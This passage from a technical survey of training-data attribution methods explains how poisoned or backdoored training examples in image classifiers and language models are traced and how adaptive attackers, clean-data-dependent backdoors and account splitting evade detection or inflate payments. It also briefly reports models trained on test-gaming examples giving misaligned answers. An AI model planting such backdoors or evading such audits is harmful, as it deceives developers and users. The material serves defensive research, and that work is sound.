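The network learned the zeros very easily. Their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, and their gradients were correspondingly small. Influence functions, which use only the model from the end of training, ranked photographs of frogs highest, although the label "frog" does not explain why the network predicted "airplane".

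TracIn did better because it includes points in training when the zeros still had sizeable gradients. In the step-by-step version, though, two nearly identical zeros could receive very different credit depending on which batch each was in, because the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude during the third pass through the data. The checkpoint version avoids this by evaluating all examples at the same points, but its results still varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

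### Scoring direction instead of length

The repair is to divide every gradient by its own length. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, it gives a score that Hammoudeh and Lowd call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\eta_i}{b}\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)}{\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(q,\theta_i)\rVert}.$$

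The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The poison and the clean email in the example would now tie at every checkpoint, because only a difference in alignment could rank one above the other. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient also stops one early checkpoint from dominating the sum.

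A variant, GAS-L, normalises each layer's gradient separately. In one image network, the first and last layers held 0.04 per cent of the weights but accounted for more than half the length of an attacked input's gradient, so they could easily mask evidence in the other layers.

Normalising also helped on unpoisoned data. Hammoudeh and Lowd took test photographs that a classifier sometimes got wrong, removed the training images that each method ranked highest, and retrained the classifier. Whatever share of the data they removed, the normalised scores did at least as well as the originals at finding images whose removal led to more errors.

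### Finding the attacked input

GAS needs a query, but an investigator may not know which inputs an attacker has targeted. Hammoudeh and Lowd's second tool, FIT, searches for them. The training set's GAS scores roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary input, but for an attacked one, a separate group of training examples usually has extremely high scores. FIT measures how far each score lies above the median, divides that distance by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect, and ranks the inputs by how extreme their top scores are.

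Once FIT has found a likely target, it removes the training examples with the most anomalous scores, retrains the model, and repeats this until the prediction changes. In an attack on a film-review classifier with 125 million weights, the training set contained 50 poisoned reviews and more than 67,000 clean ones. FIT removed 99.6 per cent of the poisoned reviews and 0.02 per cent of the clean ones. In a poisoning attack on an image classifier, it removed only 65 per cent of the poison.

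Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the attacks then failed on every input they had analysed, which was guaranteed because the procedure stops only when the prediction changes. The effect on other inputs is better evidence. In a speech-recognition backdoor attack, cleaning up after a single target cut the success rate across all targets from 100 to 4.7 per cent.

### Attackers who know about GAS

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested three adaptive attackers. The first used a fixed backdoor trigger but chose which pictures to add it to, preferring those with the lowest influence scores on a practice model. They also gave this attacker the network's random starting weights, which a real attacker would not have. GAS's area under the precision-recall curve for finding the poison fell from 0.997 to between 0.925 and 0.940.

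The second, stronger attacker altered images to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph while keeping the altered images' estimated GAS scores low. The area under the curve fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the poison, and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the attacked photograph with FIT.

These losses are small, but the test was not very demanding. Computer memory limited the attacker to 40 poisoned images and four checkpoints from its practice models, which had already cut its success rate from 78 to 64 per cent. The results also varied widely. The standard deviation of the first measure was between 0.13 and 0.25 for each of the four pairs of classes, and for one pair the poison became slightly easier to find. The layerwise variant did worse at finding the attacked photograph. Its average area over the four pairs was 0.51 before the attacker adapted and 0.37 afterwards.

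The clean-up also left most of the adapted poison in place for one pair of classes, removing only 17.5 per cent before the prediction on the chosen photograph changed. That was enough to protect the photograph, but an investigator trying to find out who supplied the poison would have missed most of the evidence.

The third attacker tried to use the defence to damage the model. Suppose a backdoor makes the model call any picture with a certain mark a dog. If the attacker puts the mark on a real picture of a dog, the poison supports a correct answer, and FIT may wrongly flag the picture as a target. It then keeps deleting data until the model misclassifies the dog. The false alarm rate was fairly low, at 5 to 20 per cent depending on the mark, but an attacker could keep trying. When a false alarm occurred, the procedure removed 28 to 51 per cent of the clean data, and the model's accuracy fell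 by 6 to 21 percentage points. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest having a person check the label of a suspected target first, or limiting how much data the procedure can delete.

### What normalising gives up

Normalising removes the advantage of a long gradient, so it might also stop a supplier from earning extra credit with unusual data. In the earlier model that predicts the mean of 100 numbers, changing a 1 to a 5 made the number almost five times as influential. That model has only one weight, so a normalised gradient is either +1 or −1. The 5 and the 1 therefore get the same score, and the supplier gains nothing from the change. But a 0.1 also gets that score, and the developer can no longer see that removing the 5 would move the mean almost five times as far as removing the 1.

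In a model with many weights, the direction of a gradient still carries information, and a supplier can try to change it. The Outlier Attack by Wang and colleagues mainly makes the model less confident, so normalising should weaken it. Their Shadow Attack aligns the supplier's gradients more closely with those of likely queries, which should raise a cosine score. None of the three attribution methods they tested used a score normalised in this way, so both effects remain predictions.

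Normalised influence functions have another weakness, because the inverse Hessian still amplifies gradients in unusual directions even after they are divided by their length. Hammoudeh and Lowd discuss an alternative, relative influence, which divides by the gradient's length after the inverse Hessian has been applied. But this calculation can take hours for a single training example, and its inventors tried it only on training sets of a few hundred examples.

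A more general drawback is that GAS scores don't measure the size of an effect. TracIn scores add up approximately to the fall in the query's loss, which a payment scheme could divide among suppliers, but GAS scores have no such total. An example that the model could predict before training on it will have a tiny gradient throughout and hardly move the weights, yet it can get a high GAS score if its gradient points the same way as the query's. An innocent supplier whose data resemble the poison could therefore come under suspicion. Hammoudeh and Lowd themselves stress that large gradients do have large effects on a model. It therefore makes sense to use GAS to list suspects, and then to retrain without them to measure their effect.

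### Length and format in language models

In a language model, the size of a gradient also depends on the length of the text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that training examples with short answers tend to have larger gradients, because their set-up averages an example's gradient over the tokens of its answer instead of summing it. A supplier could therefore probably raise or lower an unnormalised score by changing the length of its answers.

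Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on data containing known bad examples, then compared TracIn with a normalised version. In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful answers, and in another, 250 of 5,000 contained a backdoor trigger. In two more, 100 of 1,000 examples taught a false fact, either that the symbol for silver is Na or that Korea was the answer to questions about Canada. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve before and after normalising.

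| Model | Harmful answers | Backdoor | Silver | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.117 → 0.332 | 0.062 → 0.080 | 0.550 → 0.354 | 0.542 → 0.452 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.261 → 0.561 | 0.066 → 0.078 | 0.702 → 0.471 | 0.736 → 0.618 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.172 → 0.592 | 0.049 → 0.047 | 0.626 → 0.344 | 0.540 → 0.530 |

Normalising roughly doubled or tripled the scores for harmful answers. It made almost no difference for the backdoor, where both versions were close to chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to how closely the poisoned examples resembled the clean ones. The near-perfect results of GAS on film reviews therefore don't carry over to every text model. For the false facts, normalising made every score worse, possibly because the false statements contradicted what the models had already learned and so had a high loss. If so, the length of the gradient, which normalising removes,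 would have helped identify them.

Newer methods often still use cosine similarity but change what they compare. LESS, which selects fine-tuning data, first adjusts the gradients the way Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts its steps. RepT, which Li and colleagues propose, doesn't use the gradients of the weights. It compares the model's internal representation of the end of the prompt, together with the change to that representation that would make the first token of the answer more likely. RepT did far better than either version of TracIn in these tests, but the bad examples were not designed to mislead it.

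Cosine similarity has its own biases. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four-option multiple choice, and JSON, and compared the gradients in eight models. Sets of different questions with the same kind of answer had an average cosine of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while sets of the same questions with different kinds of answer had a cosine near zero.

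The bias also appears in data that LESS selected. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, LESS picked examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. This may not be a mistake, because training on the right format often improves a model's test results. But it suggests that a supplier could earn credit by copying the format of likely queries, and that a poisoner could lower the poison's score by avoiding that format. Kim and colleagues did not test either possibility.

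### Who chooses the checkpoints and layers

An outside poisoner can only shape the data, while the person who computes the scores chooses the checkpoints, layers, loss and normalisation. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that most of these choices take human judgement, and warned about an adversary "looking to prove a point" with the results.

The choice of checkpoints can matter a great deal. For a backdoor triggered by a single altered pixel, Hammoudeh and Lowd found the poison with an area of 0.04 using only the network's starting weights, 0.91 using only the final weights and 0.98 using all the checkpoints. For poison meant to make the model take a bird for a dog, the starting weights gave 0.77, the final weights 0.68 and all the checkpoints 0.89. Against the attacker who tried to keep GAS scores low, the starting weights alone averaged 0.73 and the full set 0.68,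 but the results varied so much that the difference may be chance. No single checkpoint is best for every attack. A developer who kept only a few, for whatever reason, could make poison much harder to find without touching the data, though nobody in these experiments chose checkpoints to mislead.

A dishonest party can also pick whichever attribution method supports its claim, as Schoenegger and Roth (2026) warn in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*. On seven fine-tuned models, they compared twelve methods, including ones based on raw, normalised and Adam-adjusted gradients, internal representations and simple word overlap. Rankings of the full training data agreed only moderately among gradient methods and hardly at all between methods of different kinds. An auditor can guard against such selection by fixing the method,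 layers and checkpoints before seeing any scores.

It is less clear how well normalised and similarity-based scores would work against poisoners with more resources than those in the 2022 tests. *SAGE* (2026), which removes training images that resemble known poison, describes how an adaptive attacker might try to reduce the resemblance but leaves testing this to future work. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on another poison filter, notes that attackers have repeatedly learned to suppress whatever feature a detector relied on. It argues that the important question is which features an attacker can't suppress without weakening the attack.

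Hammoudeh and Lowd's answer relies on alignment, meaning that the poison has to push the weights in the right direction at some point in training to change the model's output. A method that examines enough checkpoints should therefore be able to detect it. But this requirement applies to the poison as a whole, and each example may contribute only a little. They accept that FIT may fail when poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10 per cent, because the poison's scores are then too common to stand out.

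## Datamodels, TRAK and examples that act only in groups

Poison spread over many weak examples is a problem for any method that scores examples one at a time. This includes the usual kind of datamodel, which is built by retraining on thousands of different combinations of examples but still reduces each example to a single number.

### Fitting a datamodel

The procedure comes from *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the training set is the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 and the query is one test photograph. The researcher draws a random half of the training set, trains a network on it from scratch and records the network's margin on the query. After many repetitions, there is a table with one row per network, showing which photographs it was trained on and what margin it reached. A regression then looks for weights $w_i$ that make

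$$\hat v(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i\in S} w_i$$

as close as possible to the recorded margin for each subset $S$. The weight $w_i$ is photograph $i$'s attribution score. The regression also penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many small ones to exactly zero. This reflects a guess that each query depends on relatively few training examples.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and another 1.5 million on random tenths. Training on a half took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train about 40,000 networks a day. The same networks can be reused for every query, since only the recorded margins differ between queries.

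On ordinary data, the sum of the weights predicts the effect of removing a group of training images very well. Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, retrained, and compared the change in the margin with the sum of the removed images' weights. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. For around half of the 300 test images they examined, they could use the weights to find 250 or fewer training images whose removal would make the network misclassify the test image.

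### How TRAK avoids most of the retraining

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replace the thousands of retrained networks with a formula and a handful of models. The method has five steps:

1. Treat the trained network as if its output were linear in its weights near their final values. Training then looks like logistic regression, with the gradient of each example's output as its input.
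2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers to a much shorter list while roughly preserving the products between gradients.
3. Apply a standard formula for the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression. If $\phi_i$ is the compressed gradient of training example $i$, $\phi_q$ that of the query, $\Phi$ the table of all the training gradients and $p_i$ the probability of example $i$'s correct label, the score is
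$$\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$
4. Average over several models trained on different random subsets, because a single model's behaviour depends partly on its random seed.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero.

On average, TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also found influential data that a text search would miss. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short passages, then used TRAK to find the passages from which the model had learned particular facts. Removing the passages TRAK identified cut the model's accuracy on those facts by 34 per cent, more than twice the drop from removing the passages that state the facts.

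Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error the first three steps introduce. The leave-one-out formula adds very little. The linear approximation adds much more, and its error is of the same order of magnitude as the influence it is supposed to estimate. TRAK therefore can't reliably rank examples in exact order. It can still separate very influential examples from barely influential ones, because the linear approximation preserves the large gap between them.

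Compressing gradients can close the gap between an example's influence on a query identical to it and its influence on an unrelated query. Suppose there are $n$ training examples and $d$ weights, and the true weight vector has length $B$. The influence is of order $B^2/n$ on the identical query and $B/n$ on the unrelated one, so the two differ by a factor of $B$. Compressing the gradients from $d$ numbers to $k$ multiplies the larger influence by about $k/d$ and the smaller one by about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which reduces the ratio between them to about $B\sqrt{k/d}$. To keep that ratio well above 1, $k$ has to be much larger than $d/B^2$.

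Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 200 weights. They divided the 5th percentile of influence on identical queries by the 95th percentile of influence on unrelated ones, so a ratio below 1 means the two sets of influences overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.42 after compression to 150 numbers, but 0.89 at 50 numbers and 0.42 at 20.

The main theorems assume that the model has fewer weights than training examples, which is uncommon in large neural networks. They also assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, but a poisoner has no reason to choose examples that way. Finally, the theorems compare TRAK with the leave-one-out effect, and even a perfect estimate of that effect can miss examples that act only as a group.

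### Ten poisoned examples and two games

Suppose an attacker adds ten poisoned examples to a large training set. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if a model trained on the subset $S$ shows the planted behaviour, and 0 otherwise. In the "any-one" game, one poisoned example is enough to produce the behaviour, while the "all-ten" game requires all ten. Removing the whole group changes $v$ from 1 to 0 in both games.

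The leave-one-out effect is 0 for each example in the any-one game, because any of the other nine is enough for the attack to work. It is 1 for each example in the all-ten game, because removing any one breaks the attack.

For a datamodel fitted on random halves without the penalty, an example's weight is the average outcome with the example minus the average outcome without it. In the any-one game, an example changes the outcome only if the subset contains none of the other nine. Each of those is absent with probability 1/2, almost independently in a large training set, so the weight is $(1/2)^9 = 1/512$, or about 0.002. In the all-ten game, an example changes the outcome only if the subset contains all of the other nine, which is equally unlikely, so the weight is also about 0.002.

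An example's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the examples are added in random order. In the any-one game, the first poisoned example added makes the entire change, while in the all-ten game the last one does. Each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of being in that position, so its value is 0.1 in both games.

If the subsets contain a fraction $p$ of the data instead of half, the datamodel weights become $(1-p)^9$ and $p^9$:

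| Score of each poisoned example | Any one suffices | All ten needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Datamodel, 10% subsets | 0.387 | 0.000000001 |
| Datamodel, 20% subsets | 0.134 | 0.0000005 |
| Datamodel, 50% subsets | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Datamodel, 75% subsets | 0.000004 | 0.075 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose an investigator deletes every example that scores above 0.01. The half-size datamodel flags nothing in either game. Leave-one-out flags nothing in the any-one game, where all ten must be deleted to remove the behaviour, and flags all ten in the all-ten game, where deleting one would be enough. The Shapley value flags all ten in both games, but doesn't show whether deleting a few of them would be enough. Lowering the threshold gradually can also mislead, because in the any-one game the behaviour persists until all ten are deleted. An investigator who deletes nine,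 retrains and sees no change may conclude that those nine played no part in the behaviour.

Adding up the scores doesn't give the group's effect either, except with the Shapley value. The true effect of removing all ten is 1, but the half-size datamodel predicts 10/512, or about 0.02.

The evidence for those weights is also thin. Only one random half in 1,024 contains none of the ten examples, which is about 293 of 300,000 runs. The penalty in the regression would probably set such a small weight to zero. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to estimate, without fitting a linear datamodel, how much it would leave unexplained. In both games, the best linear fit on random halves explains 10/1,023 of the variance in the outcome, or just under 1 per cent, so this kind of check could warn an auditor.

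An attacker would usually prefer something like the any-one game, since an attack that needs all ten examples fails if a routine filter removes one. Real poison probably falls between these extremes. If any five of the ten are enough, an example changes the outcome when exactly four of the other nine are present. On random halves, this happens in 126 of 512 cases, so each example gets a weight of 0.246. The poison stands out when the typical subset contains about as much of it as the model needs to learn the behaviour.

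The best subset size therefore depends on the size of the group, which the investigator doesn't know. Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary data. Any large subset of CIFAR-10 contains plenty of planes against blue skies, so no single one seems to matter for a similar query. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group and so reveal its effect, but they make the effects of small groups harder to detect. An auditor should fit datamodels at several subset sizes, each of which needs its own set of trained models.

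### Searching for a backdoor

The same problem appeared in an early attempt to find backdoors with datamodels. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can recognise a backdoor without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". The altered pictures look plausible, and a model could learn the same association from a collection in which many cats happened to wear hats. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could also make a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet predict "tennis ball". A detector that uses only the data and the model can't distinguish planted patterns from natural ones.

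Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor's trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature $\phi$, such as a red square in the corner, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with that feature when the training subset contains $k$ others like them. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

They assume that, at the number of poisoned examples in a typical subset, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in equally many examples. They argue that a working attack has to raise the margin from low to high as poisoned examples accumulate, so the trigger's strength must be large at some number of poisoned examples. But it may not be large at the subset size the defender chose.

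To find the poison, the defender fits a datamodel for every training example and searches for a set of examples that strongly support one another's labels. An exact search would take too long, so the defender starts from many random sets and swaps examples in and out for as long as the total support improves. Examples that often end up in the final sets get high scores. The defender then deletes the highest-scoring tenth and retrains.

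They tested this on eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each. Before the clean-up, the networks correctly classified 11 to 76 per cent of pictures with the trigger. Afterwards, they got 83 to 85 per cent right for all eight attacks, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. A rival defence that needs no datamodels did slightly better on six of the attacks, but one of the other two partly succeeded against it, leaving accuracy on triggered pictures at 71 per cent.

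In one of the eight, the attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of the training set, or about 2,500 images. A random half contains about 1,250 of them, enough for the network to learn the backdoor so thoroughly that more poison made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. To check their assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues tested how well estimated strength separated the known poison from clean images. With random halves, the separation score, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.61. With subsets of 30 per cent, it rose to 0.99.

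The researchers in that experiment knew which images were poisoned, so they could see that something had gone wrong. A defender wouldn't know this and would have to try several subset sizes. The attacks were also standard ones, not designed to defeat a datamodel.

### Poison that needs clean data

In the all-ten game, every necessary example is poisoned. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe backdoors that need ordinary examples as well as poisoned ones.

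In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these examples and asked it everyday questions. It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The model trained on the combined set answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

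Longer training on the poison alone produced no German, and twenty times as much poison produced it at most 4 per cent of the time. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the rate was zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned, and highest, at 59 per cent, when 30 per cent were poisoned. Removing the names from the training prompts eliminated the effect.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three other settings. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the planted behaviour when the trigger was present.

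| Planted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0 | 72.0 |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century, after training on archaic bird names | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Giving misaligned answers, after training on examples of gaming a test | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Reading other digits as 7, in a small image classifier | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The misalignment result is the weakest because the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time and the figures come from each run's worst checkpoint.

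They attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned examples. Every one combines a number task with the name Michael, so the model could link German to either. It tends to link German to the task, which is more prominent. Everyday questions don't involve number lists, so no German appears. The clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

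They turn this into a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)},$$

where $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and a perfect match, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean ones gives 0.76.

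### Which examples caused the backdoor?

Suppose one supplier provided all the poisoned number lists and another provided all the clean ones. The model never produces German when trained on either supplier's data alone, but does so 72 per cent of the time when trained on both. Removing either supplier therefore lowers this rate by 72 percentage points. The Shapley value assigns 36 points to each supplier, as does a datamodel that includes each supplier in half of its runs. All three methods attribute the backdoor equally to the innocent supplier and the attacker.

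Scoring individual examples can be worse. In the regression model, with $q=1$, the effect of adding one poisoned example is proportional to $1/n_p^2$, and that of adding one clean example to $1/(a+n_c)^2$. With 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, each poisoned example has about 400 times the effect of a clean one, so a leave-one-out ranking would put the poisoned examples first. If there are only 1,000 clean examples, each has about 23 times the effect of a poisoned one, and the ranking would be reversed. These figures are calculated from a simplified model, not measured, but they show how the ranking could depend on the mix of poisoned and clean examples.

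Deleting the clean data would also remove the backdoor, so an investigator might think they had found the source. But the poison would remain in the training set, and the backdoor could return as soon as the developer added more clean data of the same kind.

The auditor can distinguish the two suppliers by replacing each one's answers in turn with answers from a trusted model and retraining, instead of deleting the examples. Replacing the clean answers should change little, because they were already ordinary, while replacing the poisoned ones should remove the backdoor. This test requires an assumption about what an ordinary answer looks like, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

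The finding also means that testing each supplier's data separately before mixing is unreliable, since the 5,000 poisoned lists would pass. It is unclear how often this matters outside the laboratory. The language-model experiments used two small models and almost always trained only a small set of added weights. The second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from poison alone when given at least 50,000 examples. The clean data also usually had to resemble the poison closely. General instructions had no effect in the German and bird-name experiments, although one common instruction set raised misaligned answers to 9.7 per cent.

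### Scoring groups directly

The simplest way to detect a group of examples that act together is to remove the group and retrain, but this requires guessing its members first. With just 40 suspect examples, there are more than a trillion possible groups. Most methods therefore add up individual scores. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites earlier work in which these sums ranked groups well but gave very inaccurate estimates of the size of their effects. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that choosing the examples with the highest individual scores also tends to over-count near-duplicates.

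Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs. Let $u_i$ be the inverse Hessian times the gradient of example $i$, $u_S$ the sum of these over a group $S$, and $f$ the loss of interest. With $N$ training examples, the estimated effect of removing the group is

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S,$$

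where $H_f$ is the curvature of $f$. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second contains a product for every pair of examples, which is typically positive when both push the model in the same direction.

Heo and colleagues tested the formula on groups of very similar examples, where simple sums do badly. Its predictions matched the results of retraining better than those of ordinary influence functions in all six combinations of data and model, raising rank correlation by up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn, summed over each group, did about as well as ordinary influence functions. The correction takes fairly little compute because it needs no retraining. They also used it to choose 13,534 fine-tuning examples from about 270,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 when the examples were chosen at random and 57.3 when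 they were chosen using the simple sum.

However, correcting for pairs is not enough in the any-one game. Removing any two of the ten examples changes nothing, so even an exact correction for pairs would be zero, as would one for groups of three or four. In a real model, removing a few examples may have a slight effect because behaviour changes gradually, but an estimate made near the fully trained model would be based on little signal.

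Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, keep the retraining and replace the linear regression with one built from products. If $z_i$ is 1 when example $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the two games are

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-z_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \prod_{i=1}^{10} z_i.$$

The any-one formula has over a thousand terms when multiplied out, but its product form needs only a few dozen numbers. The new datamodels fit formulas of this kind directly.

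In one test, 24 groups of training data taught a small model the steps of a reasoning task. Some groups taught the same step, so they could replace one another, while different steps were useful only together. After training runs on 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible combinations of groups, the linear datamodel's squared error was 67 per cent of the variance in the results, compared with 7 per cent for the best new version. The new version also roughly halved the error in predicting the effect of removing every group that taught one step. On more typical fine-tuning tasks, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

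These datamodels need a separate training run for every observed combination of groups, and Heidari and colleagues worked with at most a few dozen groups. That suits an audit of two dozen suppliers better than a search for ten bad documents. Someone also has to define the groups in advance, and an attacker could make them less useful by spreading poison over several suppliers. A better regression won't help if nearly every subset contains enough poison to trigger the behaviour, because the behaviour then barely varies between subsets.

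### No published attack on full datamodels

There appears to be no published attack designed to manipulate the scores of a full datamodel. Wang et al. and Keating et al. attacked TRAK, but an attack that works by changing gradients does not necessarily change the retraining results that datamodels are fitted to.

This is weak evidence that datamodels are safe. Few people have a reason to attack a method that needs hundreds of thousands of training runs, and an attacker who wanted to practise would need about as many. The half-size datamodel missed the 5 per cent backdoor on CIFAR-10, although nobody had designed the backdoor to evade it. A supplier of unusual data would probably still gain, as it did under Data Shapley, which also retrains.

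## Shapley values and payment for split or copied data

Under Shapley-based payment, a supplier can earn more by spreading its data over more accounts or submitting more copies, without altering any examples. As with unusual examples, more accurate measurement doesn't help, because the weakness is in the rule that divides the money.

### The formula and its fairness axioms

Suppose $n$ providers supply data for a model. For any group $S$ of them, let $v(S)$ be how much better a model trained on that group's data performs than an untrained baseline, for instance in accuracy on a fixed test set. Provider $i$'s Shapley value is

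$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all providers. The bracket is what provider $i$ adds to group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all $n$ providers join in random order. With 20 providers there are already about a million groups, so researchers usually estimate the value from a random sample of orders.

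In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- efficiency: the payments add up to $v(N)$, the value of the full model;
- symmetry: two providers who would add the same amount to every group receive the same payment;
- null player: a provider who adds nothing to any group receives nothing;
- linearity: if the performance measure is the sum of two others, each payment is the sum of the payments under those two.

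All four take the list of players as given. On a data market, the providers write that list themselves by opening accounts.

The other semivalues weight the same contributions differently. If $z_i(c)$ is provider $i$'s average contribution to groups of $c$ other providers, every semivalue has the form

$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\alpha_c\,z_i(c),$$

with weights $\alpha_c$ that add up to 1. The Shapley value gives each group size the same weight, $1/n$. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size. The Banzhaf value gives every group the same weight:

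$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

Most groups are medium-sized, so medium-sized groups get most of the Banzhaf weight. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) recommends the Banzhaf value for noisy training, where it did better than the Shapley value and leave-one-out on tasks such as finding bad data. However, the payments generally don't add up to $v(N)$.

### One provider with several accounts

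Burnat and Davidson give an example of a supplier who registers as two people. Providers A and B each hold data that are useless without the other's. The model is worth 1 with both and 0 otherwise, so each provider receives 1/2. A then splits its data between two accounts so that the model needs both parts. All three accounts are now indispensable and each receives 1/3, so A collects 2/3 and B receives 1/3. This could happen with real data if A owned the two halves of a set of translations.

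With $n$ indispensable providers, one that splits into $k$ accounts multiplies its payment by

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

For two providers and two accounts, this is 4/3. For ten providers, it is 1.8 with two accounts and 5.3 with ten accounts. Charging a fee for each extra account limits the gain but doesn't remove it. In the two-provider example, A gains an extra 1/6 from the second account, 1/12 from the third and 1/20 from the fourth, so with a fee of 1/10 per extra account, the second account would still be profitable but the third would not.

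Splitting data can also increase a provider's payment when nobody's data are indispensable. Suppose A and B each own two similar batches of images. The first batch in the training set adds 40 points of accuracy, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5, regardless of who owns them. The total is 75 points, and each provider's Shapley value is 37.5. If B moves one of its batches to a new account, A's value falls to 35 and B's two accounts together get 40.

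Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting raises the total on average whenever each addition of data helps less than the last, by a shrinking margin, a common pattern in machine learning. They also tested the attack on a published royalty scheme for image generators. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 logo images from each of four brands, then split each of Google's and Sprite's sets into groups of 20 and 10. Both brands' royalties rose substantially. Even for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", Google and Sprite earned more than Vodafone.

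Burnat and Davidson use the A and B example to prove that no payment rule can both give every reported account its exact Shapley value and guarantee that no provider ever gains by splitting. This holds even if extra data never lower the model's value and that value is always 0 or 1. Under exact Shapley payments, A receives 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it, so A gains by splitting. To rule out such gains, a platform has to pay something other than the Shapley value or stop treating each account as a player.

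### Copies of one's own data

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Data Markets* that anyone who has obtained data can copy them at almost no cost. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) analyse how copying affects payments. They assume that data have diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy.

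Suppose one of three providers in a market adds 3 points of accuracy on its own, 2 on average when it joins one other provider, and 1 when it joins both. Its Shapley value is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. If it submits the same data again from a second account, its total rises to 7/3. In any joining order, only the first copy adds accuracy, and having two copies makes it more likely that one joins early, when the data add more. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches 3, the value of the data on their own. The other providers are paid less, because the payments must still add up to the value of the full model.

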